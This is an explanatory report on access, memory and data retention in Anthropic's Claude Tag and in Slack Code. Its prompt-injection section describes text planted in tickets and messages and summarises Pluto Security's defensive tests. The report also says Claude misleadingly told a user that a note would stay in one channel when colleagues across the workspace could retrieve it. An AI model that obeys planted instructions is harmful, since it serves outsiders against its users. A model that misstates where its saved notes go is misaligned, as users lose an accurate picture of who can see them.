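Most personal assistants, including Slackbot, act as the user who asks, with that user's permissions. Once the user connects accounts such as Google Drive and GitHub, the assistant can access whatever those accounts can.

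This saves administrators a lot of work. The company has already decided who can see which files, and the assistant follows those decisions. If an employee loses access to a folder, the assistant loses it too. But the assistant can reach far more than most tasks need, and a system's records may not show whether the employee or the assistant made a change. Glean, which sells AI search and agents to companies, cites this confusion as one reason to give agents their own accounts.

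### Agent identity

Under the model Anthropic calls agent identity, Claude has its own accounts. It posts in Slack as the Claude app and opens pull requests as the Claude GitHub App. For other systems, such as a database of sales figures, an administrator creates a service account, which is a login for a program rather than a person. The administrator can limit that account to reading a few tables and can later close it without affecting any employee.

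Claude Tag uses both models, depending on where and how someone asks. The table shows the arrangement that Anthropic documented in early December 2026.

| Request to Claude Tag | Access it uses | Name in the other system's records |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one message from someone with a Claude account | That person's connectors | That person (pull requests show the Claude GitHub App) |
| One-to-one message from someone without a Claude account | Claude's own accounts | Claude |
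| Request in a channel or group message | Claude's own accounts | Claude |
| Request in a channel that needs the asker's own connector | The asker's connector, for that part of the work | The asker |
| Routine | Claude's own accounts | Claude |

People without a Claude account can send Claude direct messages for up to seven days, at the organization's expense. During that time, Anthropic gives them the same access that a channel they created in the workspace would have, so even in direct messages Claude Tag does not always act with the user's own permissions.

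A service account protects a company only if it is separate from employees' personal accounts. *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026), by the security software company Tenable, points out that connectors such as Google Drive use the login of the administrator who connected them. If the administrator used a personal login, everyone in the channel could ask Claude for anything that administrator can open. For this reason, Anthropic tells administrators to create a dedicated account for Claude.

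### From workspace to channel

Administrators group connectors, repositories and instructions into what Anthropic calls access bundles. They can attach a bundle to all of Slack, to one workspace or to one channel. A channel inherits everything from the levels above it, plus whatever an administrator adds to that channel. For example, a company could let Claude read its sales database throughout the workspace but change it only in the data team's private channel.

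In that case the data team's channel has two credentials for the same database, and Claude uses the one attached at the narrower level. According to Anthropic, it does not try the other if the database rejects the first. Repositories attached to a channel are added to those granted to the whole workspace, so an administrator can't take a workspace repository away from one channel by attaching a smaller set there.

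Each private channel has its own Claude identity, so Claude in the legal department's channel cannot open code that an administrator granted only to the engineers' channel, and the engineers cannot use Claude to read the legal department's files. When Anthropic published *Agent identity in Claude Tag* in June, public channels in a workspace shared one identity. Anthropic's *Identity token reference*, which covers a newer way of connecting cloud services, describes a separate agent ID for each channel, which lets a company's own systems tell the channels apart.

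### How Claude uses a password it never sees

Suppose someone asks Claude to chart last week's sign-ups. Claude writes a database query in its sandbox and sends it without a password. The request reaches Agent Proxy, a checkpoint between the sandbox and other systems. Agent Proxy checks the destination against the administrator's rules, takes the right credential from a separate store, adds it to the request and forwards the request. The database returns the figures, and Claude draws the chart.

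Neither the Claude model nor the sandbox ever receives the credential, so someone who tricked Claude into revealing everything in the sandbox would not get the database password. Claude could still misuse the account, though. A harmful request to an approved database gets the same credential as a useful one, and can succeed unless the account lacks the necessary permission.

Agent Proxy blocks requests to any internet address that the rules do not allow. New setups start with a list of permitted sites for software developers, which administrators can shorten. Web searches run on Anthropic's servers and do not pass through Agent Proxy, and GitHub requests go through a separate checkpoint.

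Companies can also avoid storing a credential with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Federated cloud access* describes a setup in which Claude's requests carry a signed token that expires after ten minutes, and the company's system decides what to allow. The token identifies the organization and the agent, and can include the Slack channel, but it doesn't identify the person who asked, so the company can't use it to accept one person's request and refuse another's.

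### The same request under both models

Suppose Sam works in marketing and has no access to the repository that holds the company's checkout code. Sam wants to see how the checkout page calculates discounts.

If Sam asks Slackbot, it searches with Sam's permissions, so it cannot show the code. If Sam sends Claude a direct message from Sam's own Claude account, Claude cannot show the code either, because it can use only the repositories connected to that account.

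Now suppose Sam asks Claude in #launch-week, a channel that an administrator has given access to the repository. Claude copies the repository into its sandbox, finds the calculation and posts it in the thread. GitHub confirms that the Claude GitHub App may read the repository, but no step checks Sam's permissions. All 19 members of the channel can read the answer. Anthropic calls this outcome "unusual" but necessary for agents that serve a whole team.

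The same rule can also give people less access than they are used to. An engineer with full access to the repository can't reach it through Claude's own accounts in a channel that lacks that access. Tenable considers this a useful limit, since Claude can make changes only where an administrator has allowed it, not wherever an individual employee has access.

Oasis Security, another security company, gives a similar example in which a marketer joins a channel for a product launch. She asks how many enterprise accounts signed up last week, and Claude gets the number from a database she has never had permission to use. After the launch, people stop using the channel, but it keeps its members and its access to the database.

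### Anthropic's argument, premise by premise

Anthropic argues that agents increasingly work long after the person who made the request has gone, and that several people in a channel direct the same agent. It concludes that no single person's permissions fit, so the agent needs its own.

The point about absence holds for routines, which may run for months. If a routine used Jordan's permissions, it could fail when Jordan left the company, or keep running with unsuitable access after Jordan changed roles. But an assistant can use the permissions of someone who is offline, as routines in Anthropic's own Claude Code and Slackbot's scheduled tasks already do. Absence is therefore a strong reason to give an agent its own identity only when the work belongs to a team. For example, a routine that monitors the company's website should keep running if Jordan resigns, but a daily summary of Jordan's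 calendar doesn't need to.

Acting as the user creates a more serious problem when several people direct the same agent. If Claude used Jordan's permissions for the whole thread, Sam could have it read files that only Jordan can open. If it switched to Sam's permissions, a task that Jordan had started might fail halfway. Claude could instead apply the permissions of whoever wrote each message, much as Slack's GitHub app uses each person's own login for their commands. That works when every command is separate, but in a long task Claude may already have read Jordan's files by the time Sam asks a question, and its answer could draw on them. Checking the sender's permissions also doesn't prevent the reply from showing restricted information to other people in the channel.

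The argument shows that a shared agent needs its own permissions, but a system could also enforce the permissions of the person asking. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* recommends enforcing both, with the stricter limit applying. In a test with a finance system, an agent that Okta had registered like an ordinary service program gave a standard employee the company's entire salary ledger. The test did not involve Claude Tag, but it shows how an agent with broad access can give employees data they aren't allowed to see.

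Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* agrees that agents need their own identity but calls for a system that judges every request by who is making it, its purpose and its risk. It also criticizes Claude's channel accounts for keeping their permissions between tasks. Okta and Curity both sell identity software, so they have a commercial interest in more detailed checks, though Anthropic has said it plans to offer one such check.

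### When joining a channel grants access

Under agent identity, adding someone to a Slack channel can let them use a database through the agent, which few people consider when they send an invitation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, notes that people join channels for visibility or convenience, and that companies rarely map who can use each agent.

The problem is greatest in public channels, which anyone in the workspace can usually join. Anthropic warns that a public channel's "join policy becomes the effective access control" for everything attached to it, and advises keeping powerful credentials in private channels. Administrators can also attach a bundle to every channel whose name matches a pattern. Anyone who can rename a channel can then move it into or out of that group, perhaps without knowing that its name affects Claude's access.

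Anthropic suggests limiting Claude's access in each channel to what the least-privileged member may see. In #launch-week, that means removing Claude's access to the repository because Sam cannot open it. This prevents Sam from reaching the code through Claude, but the engineers in the channel also lose Claude's help with it, and someone has to review the settings whenever a new member joins. The suggestion also conflicts with the same article's report that the teams that benefit most give Claude "generous access from the start". A company can ease the conflict by giving Claude low-risk tools in every channel and access to the repository only in a private channel for engineers.

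Administrators can also limit who may tag Claude. On the Team plan, they can limit it to members of their Claude organization, and on the Enterprise plan, to certain roles. Anthropic's built-in roles all include access to Claude Tag, so to exclude Sam by role, an administrator has to put Sam in a custom role without that access and make sure that no other role grants it. Sam could still read the code if an engineer asked Claude to post it in the channel.

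Claude stops searching the workspace when guests are present, because the results could include messages the guests cannot see. Anthropic applies no similar restriction when employees in a channel have different access to a connected system.

Audit logs help a company find misuse afterwards. A connected system records Claude's actions under Claude's service account, and pull requests link back to the Slack thread they came from. Administrators can see all routines and download a record of Claude's network requests. But Anthropic says there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked". It calls the network record best effort, so a missing entry does not prove that Claude made no request. Enterprise customers can retrieve full session transcripts if they have enabled Anthropic's record-export service, the Compliance API. Other customers have to match the connected system's log with the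 Slack conversation.

In June, Anthropic announced a further check that would let Claude act only if both the channel's settings and the requesting person's permissions allowed it. This would stop Sam from getting the code, even in a channel with access to it. Anthropic had not shipped the check by early December 2026, and still promised in its documentation that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked", apart from using personal connectors.

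### Personal connectors in channels

On 24 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude could use a person's own connectors when that person makes a request in a channel. Anthropic turned the feature on for all Team customers, with Enterprise customers to follow. Two weeks before the announcement, Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels* had described the feature as available to a limited number of organizations.

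In Anthropic's example, an engineer named Priya asks Claude to compare a plan in her Google Drive with the work her team has finished. Claude reads the finished code changes through the channel's GitHub access and the plan through Priya's own Drive connector. Before September, Claude could not have read the plan unless an administrator had connected Claude to a Drive account that could open it.

Claude first asks for permission in a prompt that only Priya can see. She can refuse, allow the work, or allow it on condition that she approves each result before Claude posts it. If she allows it without that condition, Claude posts the result unless an automatic check finds something sensitive, such as salaries or health information. The check, which Anthropic calls "a screen, not a guarantee", does not test whether the other people in the channel have the same access as Priya. Enterprise administrators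 can require personal review of every result. Administrators have no setting to turn the feature off for a whole organization, but they can restrict the connectors.

The change lets Priya add her own permissions to the channel's, but it does not make Claude check whether she has the channel's permissions herself. Anthropic still says that Claude will summarize a document that the asker cannot open if the channel's connector can open it.

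The feature also weakens Anthropic's June promise that a shared channel could "never become a side door" into private documents. That promise relied on Claude using no personal credentials. Now that it does use them, private material can reach a channel if its owner approves the wrong result or the automatic check misses something. But colleagues cannot use Priya's connectors, and Claude is designed to treat their replies as information, not instructions, while it works for her in a separate session that only she can open. Anthropic thus made personal permissions work in a channel by putting one person back in charge, which supports its original point about shared direction.

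### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, meant to make the agent follow an outsider's instructions. For example, a customer's support ticket might contain a sentence telling any AI that reads it to send customer records elsewhere. A person would recognize that sentence as part of the ticket, but a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and can mistake one for the other.

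An agent in a channel is particularly exposed because it reads text from many authors. Besides messages, it may open tickets, web pages and code comments written by people outside the company. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* says that Claude now looks at all messages in a channel to judge whether to join in, so text can reach it without anyone tagging it. Claude can also change things in other systems, sometimes when nobody is watching.

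The access model affects how much damage a successful attack could do. If planted text misled an assistant using a finance director's permissions, the attacker could try to reach anything the director can. Claude in a channel can use only that channel's accounts. Agent identity is therefore safer when administrators keep each channel's access narrow, but not if they attach the company's most powerful accounts to the whole workspace.

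Seaman says Slackbot has real-time safeguards that detect and defuse prompt injection, and Anthropic designed Claude to consider what it reads without obeying instructions in it. Neither company can promise complete protection. Anthropic tells users of Claude's browser extension, which faces the same problem, that "the risk is not zero".

### Pluto Security's tests

In July 2026, Pluto Security published tests of Claude Tag. Its researchers worked in a live Slack workspace they controlled, using harmless test data and their own repositories and websites, and compared Claude's behavior with Anthropic's documentation. Pluto sells a security product for companies whose employees build with AI, and promotes it at the end of the report, so it benefits when readers worry about AI security risks. But it also reported many results in Anthropic's favor.

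In every test, Claude refused the harmful instructions that the researchers had planted in Slack messages, GitHub issues, and a repository's documentation and configuration files. In one case, Claude completed the legitimate part of the task and left out the sensitive details that the planted instructions called for. The researchers also couldn't get Claude to set up a routine by planting text.

Agent Proxy also blocked Claude's attempts to contact a website that no rule allowed, and the log recorded which Slack user, channel and thread the blocked request came from. People outside a private channel could not get Claude to reveal its contents, and even members had to ask from inside the channel.

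Pluto cautions that Claude's refusals are a behavior of the model, not a control that customers can set. A model may respond differently to the same text another time, and Pluto tried only a small set of examples. It ran the tests when Claude Tag used Claude Opus 4.8, so they do not show how the other models now available would respond. A blocked website is firmer evidence because it does not depend on the model recognizing a trick.

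Most of the weaknesses Pluto found were in the product's design. Any channel member could, without approval, create a recurring task that used the channel's accounts. Notes that Claude saved in one public channel could reach people in another, as the next section on memory explains. Pluto also found that the network log leaves out GitHub activity and tool calls made through MCP. When Claude created a GitHub issue during a test, the log did not record it. A company that relied on this log alone could miss some of the most consequential things Claude can do.

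Anthropic has changed some of this since July. Pluto had found that the administrators' list of routines did not name each routine's creator, but it now does. In Pluto's test, Claude would not work in a direct message until the person connected a Claude account, but people without one can now use it for up to a week with access that belongs to the organization.

Pluto Security put most of the responsibility for security on how a company configures the product, and did not present the weaknesses as ways around controls that should have worked. Pluto's *Securing Claude Tag* recommends read-only access where possible and separate connectors for reading and for making changes. In Sam's case, read-only access would stop Claude from changing the checkout code but not from showing it to the channel.

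## What the agents remember and when they act unasked

When Claude answers a question in a Slack channel, it may use the current conversation, a search of the workspace, or notes it saved earlier. People tend to call all three memory, but asking Claude to forget a fact removes only the saved note. Claude can still find the original message by searching.

Claude can search beyond the thread and channel it is working in. According to Anthropic, it can search the workspace's public channels by keyword, much as an employee can, but it can read a channel's full history only after someone adds it to that channel. Administrators can restrict the search to channels Claude has joined.

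Notes are short statements that Claude writes and reads again in later threads. A team might tell Claude that reports should go out as tables, or that code changes belong in one repository and never in another. Claude also saves facts on its own, such as decisions people have made in the channel. If the notes don't contain the answer, Claude can read transcripts of earlier sessions in the channel. Anthropic says Claude can't search the full text of these transcripts, so people have to name a period or a topic.

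### Where Claude Tag keeps its notes

Claude attaches its notes to places, not to people. The table shows the rules in early December 2026.

| Where Claude is working | Notes it reads | Where it saves new notes |
|---|---|---|
| Public channel | The channel's notes and the workspace notes | The channel's notes or the workspace notes |
| Private channel | The channel's notes and the workspace notes | The channel's notes only |
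| One-to-one direct message | Notes on that conversation | Notes on that conversation |

Workspace notes are for matters that concern everyone, such as a company-wide convention. Claude can write them from any public channel and reads them in every channel of the workspace, but not in other workspaces.

At first, Claude automatically shared all memory from public channels across the workspace, as Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* described. If #launch-week was public, Claude could use a decision it had recorded there to answer a question in another channel. Anthropic has since given each public channel its own notes, so a fact from one channel is now available in other channels only if Claude saves it as a workspace note.

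The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* reported that a Claude set up for legal work "cannot seed memories into the engineering channel", echoing Anthropic's promise in its launch announcement that a Claude set up for sales would not pass memories to one set up for engineering. This is true if the legal or sales channel is private. It was false for public channels at launch, and is still false for any note Claude files under the workspace.

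When a private channel becomes public, Claude now keeps using the channel's notes from the private period. Previously, new sessions stopped reading them. Anyone who joins the channel can ask Claude what it remembers, so a team should review the notes before making a channel public. When a public channel becomes private, workspace notes that Claude saved while it was public remain available everywhere until an Owner deletes them.

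Anyone in a channel can ask Claude to list its notes, correct one or forget one, and owners can edit the files directly. Anthropic recommends keeping entries short, because long ones crowd out the rest, and suggests a weekly routine in which Claude drops notes that no longer apply. Even after Claude forgets a note, earlier versions of the notes stay in storage until the company deletes all the data for that channel or workspace, according to Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*.

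### A remark in a quiet channel

Suppose an engineer writes, in a public channel with six members, that the company will probably drop its payment provider in the spring. Claude saves this as a note. Two months later, Sam asks in #launch-week what is planned for payments, and Claude mentions the change.

Pluto Security got much the same result in its July tests, under the earlier rules. Its researchers had Claude save a harmless made-up fact in one public channel. A different user, who had never joined that channel, asked about it in another and received the fact word for word, with a link to the original message. When the researchers saved the same fact in a private channel, it did not appear in a public one.

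Any employee can search public channels, so Sam could already have found the engineer's remark, but only if Sam suspected that it existed. In Pluto's tests, Claude later volunteered the saved fact in reply to an open-ended question that did not mention it. Claude also revealed that other people had recently asked about the fact, which Sam would not have learned by searching for the engineer's message.

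The remark can also change when it becomes a note. In Slack, readers can see who wrote a message, when, and in what conversation, and they can judge from the word "probably" how much weight to give it. A note may leave some of that out, so a guess can end up recorded as a plan. Pluto warns that someone could plant a plausible falsehood in the same way, and that Claude would repeat it to later users as fact. The link to the original message helps if Sam opens it.

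Pluto found that Claude refused to save a value that the researchers described as an access code, warning that the team's memory was shared. But when Claude saved an ordinary fact, it misleadingly told the user that the note would be available to future threads "in this channel", although people could retrieve it across the workspace.

Under the current rules, the engineer's remark would stay in the small channel's notes unless Claude judged that it concerned the whole workspace. Users can't be sure how Claude will judge. Even if Claude keeps the note in that channel, its keyword search may still turn up the original message when Sam asks, because the new rule limits what Claude recalls from its notes but doesn't restrict its search. An engineer who wants to keep the discussion among six people needs a private channel, as they did before Claude Tag.

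### Ambient behavior

Ambient behavior is a Claude Tag setting that lets Claude post in a channel without being asked. Claude can answer a question addressed to nobody in particular, point out something relevant from another channel, or follow up on an unresolved thread that has gone quiet. Anthropic treats a channel watch separately, as a routine that someone has to set up.

At first, a small program called a classifier decided whether Claude should act, judging each new message on its own. In August, Anthropic removed the classifier and had Claude consider the wider conversation, along with its notes and standing instructions. In Anthropic's example, two engineers, Priya and Devon, are looking into the same bug. Priya posts a theory and Devon posts evidence that bears on it, but neither asks for help. The classifier would have ignored both messages. Claude now reads them together, opens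 a thread, begins to investigate and brings in both engineers.

Claude can also give a short reply, pass the message to work already in progress, or stay silent. Anthropic says silence is the right choice for most messages. It reports that the change made Claude about 30% better at judging when to speak, based on Anthropic's own criteria, such as how useful a comment was and whether a person was better placed to reply. Anthropic did not publish an error rate, so teams can't tell from this figure how many unwanted interruptions to expect.

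Anthropic has given conflicting accounts of whether Claude replies to untagged messages by default. According to *Best practices for using @Claude*, Claude responds only to tags until someone tells it to do more. According to *Control when Claude Tag responds*, it already replies to untagged messages when it judges that a reply is warranted. The August announcement also suggests that automatic replies are on by default, since it explains how members can turn them off with a switch labelled "Respond automatically". A team that adds Claude to a channel should check the switch rather than rely on either description.

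Members can also adjust this behavior in plain language, for example by telling Claude to reply only to tags or to join in on anything about software releases. Claude saves the instruction in the channel's notes, where a colleague can change it. Claude still receives new replies in threads it has already joined, and someone has to quiet each thread separately. Removing Claude from the channel stops it from reading or posting there, but its notes and transcripts remain. Its routines also continue to run, though they can no longer post there.

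In its guide to best practices, Anthropic advises teams to have Claude reply only when tagged at first, then choose a level for each channel. "An annoying agent is worse than an unhelpful one," it wrote in August. Unrequested work may also get less scrutiny. Jordan will probably read a summary critically after asking for it, but nobody is waiting for an investigation that Claude started by itself. Claude still conducts that investigation with the same accounts and permissions as any other task in the channel. A separate checker, which Anthropic runs on Claude Sonnet 5, reviews each action before Claude takes it. The checker may stop a harmful action, but it doesn't test whether the conclusion Claude posts is correct.

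### What Slackbot remembers and starts by itself

Slackbot keeps a separate memory for each user. It contains preferences, such as a concise writing style, and topics, such as a project the user is working on. Once a week, Slackbot updates these entries from the user's recent Slack activity. Slack turns this on by default, and Salesforce promotes the lack of setup as an advantage. According to Slack, the user can turn it off, edit or remove entries, and import memories from ChatGPT or Claude. A separate setting controls whether Slackbot can refer to past conversations with the user.

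Jordan and Sam can both see and correct what Claude has noted about #launch-week. Slackbot's entries for Jordan may draw on conversations with Sam, but only Jordan can edit them in Slack. A mistake in Slackbot's memory therefore affects fewer people than one in Claude's, but is also less likely to be caught.

Slack's *The AI that knows your work and organization* (2026) appeared the day after Claude Tag's launch and presented Slackbot as the better informed of the two kinds of agent. "Slackbot has been in the room all along," Slack wrote, citing decisions made in channels and details of sales deals. Most of these examples depend on searching old messages that the user has permission to see, so Slackbot didn't need to have noted a decision when it was made.

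Slackbot's scheduled tasks and event triggers run work a person chose in advance. They resemble Claude's routines more than its ambient replies, and Slack does not describe Slackbot joining a discussion on its own judgment.

### The lock-in argument

An agent that learns how a company works may become expensive to replace. In *Up the Stack* (2026), Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur, a visiting fellow there, make this argument about Claude Tag as part of a larger one about the AI business. They expect leading models to remain similar and easy to swap, so that competition pushes prices down towards the cost of running the models. AI companies can avoid this by selling products that customers find hard to leave.

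They consider Claude Tag perhaps the first major product designed to work like an employee instead of a tool. An agent like this in every team would accumulate tacit knowledge, the things people know about their work but have never written down. Unless its maker builds a way to move that knowledge, they write, the agent becomes "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired".

Claude does accumulate some knowledge of this kind. Its notes may include who owns a project, which checklist a team really uses, or a correction that someone made last month. But Anthropic advises customers to limit these notes to short, stable facts and to put longer procedures in documents or a repository that Claude can read. A company that follows this advice keeps most of the valuable material outside Claude's memory, and more of it than a company that relies on Claude to learn as it works.

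The claim that this knowledge is hard to move is partly right. Anthropic leaves Claude Tag's notes and transcripts out of an organization's data exports. Someone can still ask Claude to list a channel's notes and copy the answer, or an Owner can copy the memory files. Either method is manageable for ten channels but tedious for a thousand. Enterprise customers can still get transcripts through the Compliance API.

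The messages Claude learned from stay in Slack, so a new agent could read many of them and work out the same conventions, subject to Slack's rules on how outside companies use its data. It would not have the results Claude retrieved from other systems, which are in the transcripts, and the company would have to recreate the routines, instructions and connections. Employees would also have to learn how to delegate to a different agent. Narayanan and Kapur count such habits as another source of lock-in, and exporting data would not remove them.

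The notes would therefore make changing supplier harder, but not prohibitively hard on their own. Narayanan and Kapur base their argument on the history of business software, not on companies that have tried to leave Claude Tag, so how much harder is unknown. They also acknowledge forces against lock-in, including open standards that make agents easier to swap and large customers that demand portability before they sign. The lock-in argument also applies to Slack. A company could replace Claude Tag without moving its conversations, but leaving Slack would mean moving the record both agents learn from.

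AlphaSignal's newsletter article *The Real Claude Tag Question Is Context Ownership* turns the argument into questions for buyers, asking whether another model could use the agent's notes tomorrow and whether the team's work would continue if someone disabled Claude Tag. In support of the second question, it cites a US government directive that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all customers in June 2026. The article recommends keeping lasting knowledge in repositories, documents and issue trackers. Anthropic gives similar advice, but as a way to make the agent's notes work better.

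### Retention, training and employee privacy

Anthropic keeps a transcript of each Claude Tag session, including the messages Claude saw, who sent them, attached files, and whatever Claude retrieved from searches and connected tools. If someone later edits or deletes a message in Slack, the original wording stays in the transcript. This also applies to messages from guests, which Anthropic holds as the organization's data.

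Anthropic's *API and data retention* confirms that these transcripts have no default expiry date. On the Enterprise plan, an Owner can now have sessions deleted after a chosen period of inactivity, from 30 days to almost 100 years. The setting applies to the whole organization, cannot exempt particular channels or people, and does not delete Claude's notes. Anthropic does not notify employees when it deletes a session.

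Without that setting, a company has to delete data through other actions, which do not all work as people might expect:

- Disconnecting a workspace deletes its transcripts and notes. Anthropic gives 30 days as the limit for conversations.
- Deleting a Slack channel deletes that channel's transcripts and notes, but not the workspace notes that came from it.
- Archiving a channel or turning off Claude Tag deletes nothing.
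- Deactivating the Slack account of an employee who leaves deletes nothing either.

Neither Slack nor Claude's settings has a control for deleting a single thread's transcript. An employee who wants one removed must go through their employer or write to Anthropic.

An employee's direct messages with Claude are partly tied to the employer. Anthropic stores them as sessions with transcripts, and Claude keeps notes on each conversation. Those notes stay with the company's workspace even if the employee disconnects a personal Claude account. When a member first opens a direct message with Claude, its welcome message suggests channels, unprompted, based on the member's recent activity in public channels.

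A company on the Enterprise plan can read session transcripts through the Compliance API, although Anthropic tells users that administrators have no page or export showing the individual messages people send to Claude. Employees would be wise to assume that their employer can retrieve what they write to Claude at work.

Slack's guide to Slackbot's memory explains how to view, edit and turn off entries. It doesn't specify how long Slack keeps an entry after a user removes it, or whether an employer can read the entries.

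Anthropic's guides to Claude Tag's memory and data retention do not mention whether it trains models on the transcripts, and Slack's memory guide does not mention training either. Anthropic promises not to train on transcripts that people share through Claude Code's feedback survey, but that promise does not cover Claude Tag. Slack says that outside model developers have no access to customer data. That would prevent Anthropic from training on Slackbot conversations, but it does not rule out training Slack's own models on them. None of this is evidence that either company trains on the data, but a customer that needs a firm commitment should look for it in its contract with each company.

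## Slack Code: channels for coding agents from several companies

Slack Code gives a coding agent a temporary channel, called a code channel, for a single task. Claude Tag normally works in a thread in an existing channel.

### How it differs from an ordinary channel

Slack built code channels on its ordinary channels, so people join them, search them and get notifications from them as usual. According to Slack, anyone can join a public code channel, while a private one is open to members of the conversation it came from. Members can add other colleagues or a second agent.

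The agent names the channel after the original request. The channel appears in its own section of the sidebar, with a status such as "Working" or, if the agent needs an answer to continue, "Needs attention". An Artifacts area collects what the agent produces, including code changes, documents and live previews of web pages.

Slack recommends code channels for work that is too unwieldy for one thread. At the launch event, Malte Ubl, the chief technology officer of Vercel, gave the example of a team that needs to discuss the design, architecture and optimization of the same feature (GoTranscript, *Slack Code Makes AI Coding a Shared Team Workflow*). In a code channel, each discussion can have its own thread, so they don't get tangled together. Slack also suggests using code channels for work other than coding, such as writing a marketing plan or marking up a contract.

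### One bug from report to archive

Salesforce's *Agentic coding is now multiplayer* illustrates the feature with a bug that makes the label on an online shop's "Buy now" button hard to read in dark mode. A product manager who sees the bug report in a Slack channel can mention a coding agent and ask for a fix instead of waiting for an engineer.

The agent opens a code channel linked to the original conversation and brings over its messages, screenshots and documents. People can also create the channel by hand from Slack's Agents & tools tab.

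The agent then examines the code. In the version of the example on Slack's product page, it reports that the text is too light and asks which color to use. A colleague, Zoe Maxwell, replies with two color codes, and the agent changes three files.

Everyone in the channel can open the diff, which compares the old code with the new. They can comment on a single line, or collect several comments and send them to the agent together. A designer who doesn't read code can look at the button in a live preview instead. Anyone in the channel can also stop the agent and give it a different instruction.

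Once the fix looks right, the product manager brings in an engineer to check the diff and try the preview. The engineer tells the agent to open a pull request on the code host, usually GitHub. Salesforce says the approval takes place in Slack, but the merge may happen on the code host. Katie Steigman, Slack's vice president of product, demonstrated a similar change at the launch event and said she would "go into GitHub" to merge it.

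Finally, the agent posts an update in the original conversation and archives the channel. People can still read and search the messages but can't add new ones. If nobody closes a code channel, Slack removes it from the sidebar after seven days without activity.

Steigman and Bowman compare the archived channel to an audit log. The channel preserves the discussion and whatever the agent posted, which is useful when someone asks six months later why a button changed color. But it may not include every command the agent ran on its own computer. To investigate a serious fault, a company would also need the code host's history and the agent maker's records.

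### What Slack supplies and what the agent must do

An outside agent needs a Slack permission named code.channels:manage, which lets it create and manage code channels. Its developer then has to program it to do several jobs, which Slack's developer blog describes:

- decide when a task deserves its own channel, and create one from the existing conversation
- report its progress and keep its status up to date
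- publish its work in forms Slack can display, such as diffs, canvases, web previews and interactive panels
- take in comments and carry on with the task
- archive the channel at the end.

Slack supplies the channel, including membership, notifications, permissions and search, and displays the work the agent publishes, so developers don't have to build a separate place for teams to review it. Vercel used Slack Code to give its agent a dashboard with a running summary, a list of action items and a timeline of the investigation.

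Customers use their own paid access to each partner's agent and connect the agent to their repositories. Slack does not supply the model, the computer where the agent tests its code, or the code host. Salesforce promises "no new infrastructure or identities to manage", which is reasonable for permissions within Slack, but a company that uses Claude still has to decide which repositories the Claude GitHub App may access.

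In August, Slack limited the beta of its programming interface for code channels to selected partners. It has since added support for code channels to its command-line tool for developers, and by late November *Build on the platform that agents and AI call home* invited developers to build their own agents with the interface, but did not mention whether Slack had lifted the August restriction. Slack also requires agents in code channels to come from the Slack Marketplace, its app store, according to its help pages. At the launch event, Slack's staff used a coding agent they had customized for their own codebase, so a private agent is technically possible. It makes sense for another company to confirm that it can get access before building one.

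### Which agents work in code channels

Not all published lists of launch partners include OpenAI. The Next Web's *Slack launches Slack Code, where teams and AI agents build together* lists ChatGPT as a founding partner, as does Salesforce's main announcement. Nuñez names only the agents from Anthropic, Cognition, GitHub and Vercel.

OpenAI was a launch partner, but its agent wasn't ready. Steigman and Bowman listed ChatGPT as "available soon" on 20 August, but in the same post they invited readers to mention it and watch a code channel open. On 25 August, Salesforce (2026) included ChatGPT without that label in a press release from Singapore. A day later, Slack's developer blog still listed it as "available soon". Slack's product page leaves ChatGPT out of its list of supported agents, so a company that wants to use it should check the current list first.

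| Company | Agent | Status at launch | What it does in a code channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude, through Claude Tag | Available | Posts a summary in the original thread while the work continues |
| Cognition | Devin | Available | Tests its changes in a browser and posts a recording of the result |
| GitHub | Copilot | Available | Drafts a fix from a plain-language description, for an engineer to review |
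| Vercel | Vercel's agent | Available | Posts a link to a live preview of each change |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Announced as "available soon" | Not described at launch |

Accounts of the launch also differ on which Anthropic product is involved. Nuñez and Salesforce's press release name Claude Code, while Steigman and Bowman describe Claude Tag, which people reach by typing @Claude in Slack.

### What happens when someone tags @Claude

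When tagged, Claude normally starts work in a thread rather than a code channel. Steigman and Bowman write that it can open a code channel "when a user asks". According to Slack's help page, users can request one from any agent by mentioning it and saying that they want a code channel. Devin can start work without being tagged. In Cognition's demonstration, it responded to a bug report by beginning a fix in the thread, and it could move the conversation to a code channel if the task grew large enough.

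Anthropic's guides to sessions, bug fixes and billing don't mention code channels, but Slack treats a code channel as a channel, so the general rules for channels probably apply. Under those rules, Claude would use its own accounts, and the work would draw on a usage balance that the organization funds, no matter who asked for the fix.

Anthropic does not specify whether a new code channel gets the same repository access as the channel where it was requested. Suppose an administrator has given Claude access to the checkout repository only in the engineers' channel, and someone there asks Claude to open a code channel. If the access doesn't carry over, Claude could read the bug report but not the code. But if it does carry over and the new channel is public, anyone who joins could ask about code that the administrator meant for engineers. The quickest way to find out is to ask Claude in the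 new channel what it can access.

Slack also lets people start a code channel from a direct message. If that is a one-to-one conversation with Claude, the task would presumably switch from the sender's access to the organization's, and would be billed to the organization's balance instead of the sender's seat. A task that relied on the sender's personal connectors might then need new permission to use them.

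### The same fix in a thread and in a code channel

Someone could handle the "Buy now" bug without a code channel by replying to the report with @Claude, naming the repository and asking for a fix. Anthropic recommends defining what counts as finished, such as passing automated tests and a pull request that links back to the thread. Claude then posts a link to a draft pull request, and an engineer reviews it on GitHub.

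| | Claude Tag thread | Code channel |
|---|---|---|
| Where people follow the work | Under the original bug report | In a new channel, with a summary in the original thread |
| Where they review code | On GitHub | In Slack's diff view or on GitHub |
| How they see the result | Files, images or web pages that Claude posts | The same, plus a live preview inside the channel |
| Room for discussion | One thread | Several threads |
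| How others join | They reply in the thread | They join the channel, or a member adds them |
| What remains in Slack | The thread | An archived channel that people can search |

If someone reports the bug in the wrong channel, Claude Tag lets a person fork the thread to the existing channel of the team that owns the code, without creating another channel. The conversation continues there, and a link to it appears in the original thread. Both channels must be public, and the person and Claude must both belong to the destination channel.

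The thread is probably enough for changing two colors. A code channel is more useful when a designer wants to compare several versions, an engineer has comments on particular lines, and the product manager needs to follow both discussions. The agent and its model are the same either way, so any improvement in the code has to come from better feedback.

### The case for coding in the open

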